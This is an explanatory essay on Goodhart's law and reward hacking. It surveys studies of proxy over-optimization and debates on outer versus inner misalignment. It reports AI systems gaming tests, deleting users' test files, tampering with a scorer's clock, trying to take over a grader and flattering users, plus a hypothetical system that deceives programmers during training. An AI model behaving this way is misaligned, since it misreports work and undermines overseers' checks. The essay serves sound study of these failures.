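Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that optimizing a proxy will at first improve the true return and later reduce it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains this pattern geometrically.

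In a simple example, a boat has six minutes. It needs two minutes to reach each target on the course and one minute for each target in the lagoon. Every target is worth 1 point, but the designer cares only about those on the course. An untrained boat hits nothing. As training makes it faster at reaching both kinds of target, it hits two of each, for a score of 4 points and a true return of 2.

The boat now wastes none of its six minutes, so it can raise its score only by giving up a course target, which frees enough time for two lagoon targets. By the end of training, it hits six lagoon targets, scoring 6 points with a true return of 0. The reward stayed the same throughout training, and following it improved the true return only while the boat still had wasted time to use.

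In the general version, the coordinates are the visit counts from the map of policies, and the limits on what an agent can do form flat walls around the map. Training moves in the proxy's uphill direction. The true return also rises as long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's uphill direction. Training can hit more walls the further it goes. At each one, it has to turn and follow the wall, and the new direction may lower the true return.

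Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it, using small simulated environments that included grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended them into proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They call this common though not universal, but about four in five cases showed no drop. Because the rewards were random, the figure provides little evidence about proxies that people design on purpose.

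Proxies further from the true reward led to larger drops. Agents that discounted the future heavily had slightly smaller drops, which agrees with the idea behind MONA, but the correlation was only 0.07.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer estimates θ, the largest angle by which the proxy's direction might differ from the true one. Training should stop as soon as

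proxy gain ÷ distance moved on the map < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the boat example, the proxy's vector, (1, 1), has a length of 1.41 and is at 45 degrees to the true reward, so the threshold is 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 until the boat's time is fully used and 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops training at two targets of each kind. If the designer had assumed that the proxy was at most 15 degrees from the true reward, the threshold would have been 0.37, and training would have continued until the boat never left the lagoon.

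With the correct angle, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a drop in any possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. Its main weakness is that measuring the angle precisely requires already knowing a good deal about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expert judgments.

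### Nine flawed rewards and stronger agents

In earlier experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) tested what happens when the agent itself becomes more capable. They wrote true rewards and nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

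| Kind of flaw | How the proxy goes wrong | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right ingredients, wrong proportions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the same idea | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | Measures only part of the area or period that matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp and never merged. As a hypothetical example, if ten cars each drive at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If one car stops and the other nine speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, so the reward increases even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

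The change came abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions, and they worry that a developer who extrapolated from smaller agents would get no warning.

In most tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for agents that later hacked the proxy, so a designer who checked the correlation early in training would have been reassured.

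Training length mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, the true reward did not drop as networks grew under a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on such a proxy for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

Some of the drops depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people before they see many infections. Many public health officials would probably approve of that policy. The researchers also deliberately made all nine proxies flawed, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real designers go wrong.

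### Optimizing too hard against a reward model

Developers usually train chatbots using a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimize against one. Collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized for the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold model.

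The experiments used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which has a language model write n answers and selects the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected from 10 was "A sponge", and the answer selected from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

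The curves depend on the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R relative to the starting policy fits

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much optimization helps, and β how quickly that help runs out. Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in plots, so this example uses α = 1 and β = 0.2. For best-of-n, the gold score then peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where it is α²/4β = 1.25.

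| Answers per question | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, the first 16 answers give roughly four fifths of the possible gain. Sampling too many answers does only mild damage, because even 60,000 aren't enough to move far from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how far it can move. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score reaches 1.79 at d = 4.5, then falls to zero at about d = 12.2.

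The formulas had some predictive success. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 above average then has an expected quality only 2 above average, but a higher score still means a higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

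Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gains from optimization shrank more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters and one with 1.2 billion reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimize more. This seems at odds with Pan and colleagues' results for larger networks, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Because a model supplied the gold score, the experiment leaves out the errors human judges make. Gao and colleagues give OpenAI's grasping robot, which only appeared to hold its object, as an example of what their setup can't capture.

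Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning fits them as well. A correction for answer length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

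The newest work in this line asks how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. From a simplified theory, they derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K is larger than log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement, so developers should let K grow in step with log M. Data helps very slowly under this law. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6, or about 40%, for 500 times the data.

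The law fitted Aouad and colleagues' measurements well, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so the law still needs testing in actual reinforcement learning and with human judges.

### Tests on language models from 2025 and 2026

The experiments of 2022 used small networks or GPT-3 models. Later studies of much stronger language models confirm that proxy and true scores diverge, but they complicate the claim that more capable agents hack more.

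*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests for each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as real users would. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. *SpecBench* treats the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. Longer search did not reliably close the gaps, and in several settings it widened the worst ones.

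The gaps also grew with task size. At the 90th percentile, they rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

A gap does not always mean gaming. A model may build each database command correctly but fail to make the commands work together because it programs poorly, and Zhao and colleagues' measure can't distinguish that from a shortcut. One agent clearly gamed its tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But the smaller gaps of stronger models may partly reflect better engineering rather than less gaming.

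Reinforcement learning itself seems to have the opposite effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model that had further reinforcement learning, on identical tasks and finds that R1-Zero hacked substantially more often. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests a way to reconcile the results. A larger or better-pretrained model may better infer what people want, while more training on a flawed reward strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Pan and colleagues used network size as a stand-in for optimization, and the two may be hard to separate in small agents trained from scratch.

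*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts Leike and colleagues' gridworlds for language models. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but the hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. The proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true score hovered around zero. The paper presents this as Goodhart's law, but under Goodhart's law the true score usually rises before it falls, and here it never rose. A designer who checked the true score even once during training would have had reason to stop.

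Task difficulty also affects how often models game their objectives. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests five models in text games with planted loopholes and finds that most hack more as the games get harder. This agrees with Gui's study of models that search for leaked fixes.

### Proxies that held

Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no drop in the true reward as networks grew. In one of the four, the Riverraid agent earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's ordinary score, which goes up when the player destroys enemies. Larger networks shot less, but they also survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so their true scores rose. The proxy worked because flying well increased both rewards. Even so, some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level,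 where it could survive without shooting.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a more general account of when optimization stays useful. It treats the proxy score as real quality plus an error, and usefulness depends on which of the two produces the most extreme scores. Suppose errors never exceed 1 point while quality can reach 100. An output that scores 100 then has a quality of at least 99, however hard the agent has searched for it, so stronger optimization keeps improving the result. This case is known as benign Goodhart. If instead quality never exceeds 1 and errors can reach 100, the highest scores are almost entirely error. Stronger optimization then becomes useless, or harmful if the outputs with large errors also tend to be worse.

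This may explain why training on wins at Go works so well, since a program can hardly be wrong about who won. It is less reassuring for rewards that can be completely wrong about a single output, as when a test suite accepts a program that just returns the expected answers.

Skalse and colleagues also remark that, by 2022, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care. That claim is harder to make after the coding models of 2025 and 2026, but many trained systems do work, including many trained on imperfect rewards.

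### What the common remedies assume

Patching a reward depends on somebody noticing the hack and knowing what to forbid, and on the new rule leaving no other hack within the agent's reach. A patch can succeed completely, as it does for the cleaning robot with fixed plans, where adding the bedroom to a reward that covered only the attic makes the proxy unhackable. In larger tasks, if the patched reward is still not equivalent to the true reward, some change of policy will raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The practical question is whether the agent will find such a policy during training.

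In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, a better reward and a larger model each reduced hacking. With the better reward, clean data and the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, the hacking rate was still 11.9%. Written prohibitions are also a kind of patch, and in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

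Another common remedy keeps the trained policy close to the starting one, usually by subtracting a KL-divergence penalty from the reward. This assumes the starting policy behaves acceptably and rarely hacks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Share at the start | Real quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
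| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At the start, the average quality is 0.74. An agent that maximized the proxy without restraint would always produce C, the worst output, and the average would drop to 0.4. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy gives each output a share proportional to

starting share × exp(proxy reward ÷ λ)

With λ = 0.02, A gets about 90% and C about 10%, and the average quality rises to 0.85. The penalty works here because C was rare. If C had started at 20%, with A and B at 40% each, the same penalty would let C grow to 58%. The average quality would fall from 0.68 to 0.61, so a policy that stayed "close" would be worse than an untrained one.

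Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also note that KL divergence is a crude measure of change, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

The remaining approach is better oversight, which assumes that the overseer can accurately judge the behavior that training pushes the policy toward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this: a reward model or automatic checker has to compress many human values into a single score, which discards some of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect hacking by comparing each agent with a trusted one, but every detector they report in detail performed close to chance on at least one task. They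 add that if agents were trained against such a detector, it would become another target to exploit, so it would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

Developers can also collect fresh human comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

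β · d · log k

With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the peak of 1.79. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. It also assumes that the new judgments are correct, unlike those of the people who watched the grasping robot.

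## When the reward is to blame and when it is not

How to repair a misbehaving system depends on where the fault lies. If the reward function rewarded the bad behaviour, a better one should help. If the reward was sound but the policy learned the wrong behaviour from it, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin, the designers need different training situations. Checking whether the undesired behaviour scored well under the reward quickly identifies the fault for a boat in a video game, but the answer is less certain for language models already in use.

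### Score, cause and goal

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo offers several definitions because he thinks the simplest one fails in the cases that matter most. It uses the original reward function to score the behaviour, and it works when the new setting resembles the training environment. In a very different setting, people may disagree about what the original reward would have been. Suppose a company trains a model on human ratings of customer emails and then lets it negotiate contracts. The raters never judged a contract, so the score depends on which raters we imagine asking and what we imagine telling them.

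Under Ngo's next definition, a failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were mainly responsible, and inner if the cause was mainly inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning process to favour some solutions over others that earn the same reward. To make this more precise, Ngo suggests asking how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. In CoinRun, there was nothing to correct, because every reward the agent received for reaching a coin was right.

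Under this definition, whether a failure counts as outer misalignment depends on the tools designers have. At present they mostly reward what a policy does. If they learned to reward or penalize the network's internal activity too, better rewards could prevent more failures, so more failures would count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage, since a visible fault in the reward is easier to fix.

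His third definition is about the policy's goals. He defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks how highly the policy values those outcomes. A policy is misaligned if the goals it holds for their own sake fit human preferences poorly, and the misalignment is outer to the extent that different rewards could have prevented the policy from learning those goals. A policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

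Ngo mostly uses this last definition, because he worries that judging by behaviour puts too much weight on the failures of existing systems. But this definition is hard to apply. DeepMind had found neurons in a Quake III agent that responded when an opponent took the agent's flag. Ngo writes that even in that case, nobody knew exactly how such representations influenced the agent's behaviour.

Ngo puts reward tampering in a third class under all of these definitions. He imagines a reward function that runs on easily hacked hardware and an agent that learns the goal of hacking it. Neither the designers' formula nor the way the policy generalized seems to be at fault, since the formula may be good and the policy pursues the number it was trained on. Ngo expects such cases to matter little as a source of bad goals, because tampering is so complicated that only an already misaligned agent would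 attempt it.

That expectation looks less reliable now that o3 has altered the scorer's clock in METR's tests with only a little code. But METR was evaluating a finished model, so the incident can't show whether tampering during training gave the model its goals.

### A quiz for alignment researchers

In *Pop quiz* (January 2023), Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, imagines an AI system that proposes changes to a company's code. Programmers check each change, and the system earns a reward if they merge it. Their judgements during training are always correct. After release, the system forces captive people to spend their days merging changes that only add useless print statements. Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify this failure, and a majority called it outer misalignment.

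Shah also gave the researchers a longer version of the story, which added that the system had noticed it was in training and had written useful changes only to win the programmers' trust. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the longer version only adds information to the shorter one, so a person who is sure that the longer one is inner misalignment can't also be sure that the shorter one is outer. Shah is less confident that researchers remain confused when they have time to think, since people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the quiz.

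The failure is hard to classify partly because nobody in the story wrote down exactly what the reward was for. It could have been for how well a change works in a programmer's judgement, in which case the useless changes would score low and the failure would be inner. It could also have been for getting a programmer to merge the change, which would make the useless changes score high and the failure outer. Both descriptions fit every reward the system received in training, so choosing between them means deciding what the reward would have been in a situation that never came up. A commenter objected that a reward that was never given can't have influenced the model, so it makes little sense to use it to classify a failure. Shah agreed that this was another good reason for doubt.

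Reward models raise a similar problem. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers designers who have a perfect reward signal that takes too many resources to use throughout training. They train a reward model on it, the model makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and the agent exploits those mistakes. The failure is outer if the reward model is the standard, because the agent does what that model rewards. If the standard is the perfect signal, the reward model has failed to generalize, rather than the agent. The working definition avoids this ambiguity by taking the proxy reward to be the number the training code computes.

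Another test that Shah discusses is based only on the feedback the system received during training. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. This suggests repairing the feedback for outer failures and varying the training situations for inner ones. But the test requires a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both versions of the quiz are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the system chose them for good reasons, the longer version becomes outer, because the programmers rewarded changes that the system wrote to deceive them.

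Real training mixes good and bad feedback, and there is no agreed number of bad rewards that makes a failure outer. Shah therefore advises against classifying arbitrary failures as outer or inner, though he accepts Coast Runners and CoinRun as clear examples of each. He would keep the underlying ideas as steps in a plan: decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, then look for situations where the system would still act badly.

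### Threats and requirements

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks people use the terms "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" in two different ways. In a comment under *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, he first defines them as threat models, or ways a catastrophe could happen. In this sense, outer misalignment is a catastrophe that results from faulty rewards, while inner misalignment is one that happens because the AI pursues bad objectives for some other reason, whether or not the rewards are faulty.

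Outer and inner alignment can also refer to the two requirements of one particular safety plan. The designers have to find a way of giving rewards that would lead to good outcomes if the AI maximized them, and then make sure that the AI tries to maximize them. A developer can address the threat of outer or inner misalignment without meeting the matching requirement. AI control, for example, addresses inner misalignment by restricting and monitoring a system so that it can't do much damage even if its goals are bad.

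Greenblatt requires only that the reward hold up against the particular AI that trains on it, given that AI's abilities. This is weaker than requiring it to withstand unlimited optimization, which the theorem of Skalse and colleagues rules out for almost any imperfect proxy. The invented boat race with slow targets would meet this requirement, since a well-trained boat would finish the course even though the score is hackable in theory.

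His version of the outer threat is also broader than the test by score, because it includes an AI that picks up bad habits from faulty rewards and later does something the same overseers would have caught and punished. That act is inner misalignment if we classify it by the score the original reward would give it, but outer misalignment if we classify it by its cause. The same question of classification arises in Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, in which models that had learned to game coding tests also misbehaved elsewhere.

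### The boat and the unit-test agent

The Coast Runners boat is a case of outer misalignment whether the term is defined by score or by cause. Circling earned more points than racing, and a reward for finishing would have made it earn less. OpenAI observed the circling in the same game where the points had reinforced it, so classifying the case doesn't require an imagined situation. Only Ngo's definition, which is based on goals, leaves room for doubt, because nobody looked inside the network. A small policy may have learned to react well to targets without representing any outcome as a goal.

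Farquhar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agent that wrote the same test ten times. It also got a higher return by misbehaving, 1.04 rather than 0.60 in the worked example. The training feedback was straightforwardly bad because it rewarded a function that did not work. But this case has two complications that Coast Runners doesn't.

MONA prevented the hack by changing which rewards reinforced which step, without changing the formula for any reward. So the hack arguably had two causes, a reward based on the agent's own tests and a training method that let this reward shape how the agent wrote them. Removing either would have been enough. This is a good example of Shah's warning that a failure often has no single root cause. The reward is still to blame, because a reward based on the hidden tests would have prevented this hack under either training method.

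The agent's tests were also part of the system that scored its code. The code would have scored badly on a sound set of tests, which is the pattern that led Ngo to treat tampering separately. But his exception probably covers this case. He is willing to treat manipulation of human supervisors during an episode as ordinary misbehaviour, and writing weak tests during an episode is much closer to that than to breaking into the computer that stores the reward.

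### When a released model deletes a user's tests

In 2025, many people described o3 and similar models as reward hacking when they cheated on customers' programming tasks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the label. He defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning by a strategy that the people who set up the reward did not want. A released model gets no such reward when it fixes a customer's code, apart from occasional user ratings, which Byrnes doubts have anything to do with the cheating.

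The model might have cheated successfully in training and continued to cheat afterwards. But Byrnes pointed out that OpenAI might instead have used tasks on which cheating was impossible, and that this training might still have made the model so single-minded about results that it cheated once it could. The customer would see the same deleted test file in both cases, but only the first case involves reward hacking.

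One reply pointed Byrnes to Anthropic's statement that the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from reward hacking during training, and added that OpenAI had suggested something similar. He became much more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training may explain why such models cheat. He still thought a customer would be wrong to say that the model had "reward-hacked" by editing a test.

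Another reply proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for other cases, since a language model also receives specifications through its prompt. Byrnes gave the example of a customer who writes, "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." If the model deletes the tests, it has disobeyed the specification rather than satisfied it in an unintended way. The other person agreed. Deleting the tests would be specification gaming if the prompt had asked the model to get all the tests to pass, and a failure to follow instructions if it had asked only for debugging. A prompt that asks for passing tests and also forbids cheating falls somewhere in between.

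A third participant defended the looser usage, saying that people often apply both terms to any undesired behaviour that an evaluation would score highly, particularly if a similar evaluation could plausibly appear in training, and that it is useful to have a word for this that doesn't depend on where it happens. Byrnes replied by asking which objective a model was scoring highly on when it deleted a customer's test.

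Byrnes's narrow definition seems better for diagnosis. "Reward hacking" suggests a cause, but a customer who sees a deleted file has no evidence about what caused it. The looser usage does less harm in an evaluation such as ImpossibleBench, where a program counts passed tests.

Whether deleting the test file is an example of outer misalignment depends on facts about training that only the developer has. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there is fairly good evidence that it is, because Anthropic found the same special-casing in the model's training transcripts. If the tests that determined a model's reward were always hidden and out of reach during training, deleting visible tests would have earned no reward, and the habit would have to have another cause.

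### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In a small trial before release, users had seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

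Farquhar and colleagues use a chatbot that agrees with mistaken users as their example of a single-step reward hack. But Byrnes thinks flattery counts as reward hacking only if the average user dislikes it, even when it came from training on users' choices, and he guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of it. On this view, the reward measured what users wanted and the model supplied it.

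His objection is a useful warning against calling every unattractive result a hack, but it is hard to reconcile with his own definition, which refers to what the people who set up the reward wanted. Those people worked at OpenAI, which withdrew the model. If they wanted a chatbot that gives people honest and useful answers, a reward that favours flattery failed to capture their intent, however much users enjoyed the result. If they had wanted only to please users, the reward would have matched their intent, and critics would have to fault OpenAI's aim instead.

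Users' wishes are not simple either. A person may enjoy a compliment on their business plan, rate the reply highly, and regret a month later that nobody criticized the plan. A thumbs-up given seconds after the reply can't record that regret. So even a company that cared only about its users could reasonably call the rating a faulty proxy.

The ratings were part of the reward, and users saw the flattery in the same sort of conversations that had produced the ratings, so blaming the reward requires no guess about situations outside training. OpenAI's account leaves it unclear how much the ratings contributed to the flattery compared with the other changes, so it is safer to blame the reward as a whole than the thumbs-up ratings alone.

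### Whether reward is what a policy wants

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged the picture behind all of these tests in 2022, arguing that people wrongly imagine reward as the thing a trained policy will try to get. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour. But training has never strengthened thoughts about pressing the button, so Turner sees no particular reason for the robot to want to press it.

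Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such policies need not aim at reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most people don't organize their lives around that. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes along with it. If the agent receives reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

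Critics have replied that Turner's argument applies to a narrow class of learning algorithms, and that fewer researchers had made this mistake than he supposed. Turner had limited the argument to certain algorithms, and in 2025 he added a correction. He had not understood that a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it can have thoughts about reward early enough for training to strengthen them. The evidence from Anthropic's Hacker-Opus doesn't clearly favour either side, since the model tried to take over a grader but showed no sign of seeking reward beyond the task at hand.

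Turner's argument does not change the diagnosis of Coast Runners, because points for circling strengthened circling whether or not the boat "wanted" points. But it undermines the assumption that a reward is faulty whenever it differs from what the designer values. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives the example of a trainer who teaches a dog to stand on its hind legs by rewarding it for raising its front paws slightly. Nobody values slightly raised paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand.

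A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by rewarding small lifts of its paws. Judged by that first reward alone, a dog that barely lifted its paws would do well, and the reward would look misspecified. The dog still ends up standing, presumably because the trainer stops rewarding small lifts once it can do better. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle received a similar reward to help it learn, but it rode in circles because nobody changed the reward as it learned. A gap between the reward and the designer's wishes therefore leads to misalignment only if it strengthens behaviour that survives to the end of training.

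### Whether the split makes alignment harder

Turner also challenges the split itself. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes a common strategy in three steps: express what people want very accurately in a loss function, the number that training tries to reduce; train the AI with it; and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. He argues that each step introduces a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Building an aligned AI seems to him easier than building a grading procedure that stays accurate however cleverly an AI tries to exploit it. Such a procedure is also unnecessary, since a loss function can shape good behaviour without fully stating what people want.

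The results on hackable proxies support Turner's view that a robust reward is hard to specify, though Greenblatt's version of the plan requires less of the reward. Shah shares some of Turner's doubts about the terms "outer" and "inner" but still finds it useful to separate the problem of giving good feedback from the problem of new situations when organizing the work.

Turner instead asks directly how training can build good ways of thinking in a network. Progress on this question is harder to check, because an engineer can compare a boat's score with its position on the course in an afternoon but has no comparable test for whether a network thinks well. For narrow tasks with a clear outcome, looking for faults in the reward remains more practical.

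### More hacking after training on clean answers

Turner supervised an experiment based on his view. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner tested whether a model could learn to hack from training that never rewarded hacking.

They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and short programming problems that came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case. Azarbal and colleagues then followed three steps:

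1. They generated answers with an instruction that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. Under this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They removed the hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, filtered the results with a language model as judge, and checked many by hand, which caught another two or three hacks. This left 146 examples.
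3. They trained the model on these answers but deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A comparison model, trained on honest answers with the instruction left in place, hacked less often than before. Neither set of training answers contained hacks, so the labels can't account for the difference.

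The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the error, then wrote an ordinary, correct function. Training on that example rewards an honest answer, but it also teaches the model to think about workarounds nobody asked for.

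Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same data to test whether the effect depended on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. GPT-4o hacked more after the training than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less. All three hacked more than they did after the comparison training. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on a hidden signal, and whether the data raises or lowers a model's absolute rate of hacking depends on its starting rate.

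The filter behind the "perfect labels" checked for special-casing, not for bugs. In one of ten randomly chosen answers that Azarbal and colleagues published, the code is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 1 for [0, 1], which is already sorted. An ordinary bug can't easily explain why the model began to hack more, but the training set did include some incorrect programs.

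Commenters raised more serious doubts. One noted that nobody had trained a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the proposed explanation directly. Another suggested that removing hacks leaves a larger share of problems that are hard to hack, where talking about a hack without carrying it out may be as close to hacking as a model can get. A reader of the Alignment Forum version also pointed out that filtering makes training differ from testing, because hacks are missing from the training data but still possible during testing.

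The experiment used supervised training on selected examples, not reinforcement learning, and Azarbal and colleagues write that this mechanism is almost certainly not why current commercial models hack. Still, the experiment shows that a deployed model's hacking doesn't prove that its training rewarded hacks. Byrnes's alternative explanation for o3 is therefore worth taking seriously, even though Anthropic's training records are evidence against such an explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

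Shah's quiz left open whether the feedback in the experiment was good. If we judge it by the outputs it reinforced, it was flawless as far as hacking goes, and the failure is inner. But some of those outputs came with suspicious reasoning, so the feedback was faulty if we also judge it by the reasons it reinforced. Turner accepts this second description, and he and his co-authors suggest that designers might need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right results. This fault is much harder to fix than a wrong label, because developers who penalize suspicious reasoning risk teaching a model to hide it.

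### Where the definitions agree

| Case | Scored by the training reward | Feedback during training | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Runners boat | High | Paid for circling | Requiring the policy to have a goal |
| Unit-test agent | High | Paid for code that did not work | Counting the agent's own tests as tampering |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Probably high | Included ratings that favoured flattery | Taking users' approval as the designers' aim |
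| Released model that deletes tests | Depends on how the training tests worked | Known in part for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unknown for most models | The developer's training records |
| GPT-4o-mini after clean training | Low | No hacks, but some suspicious reasoning | Requiring good reasons as well as good outputs |

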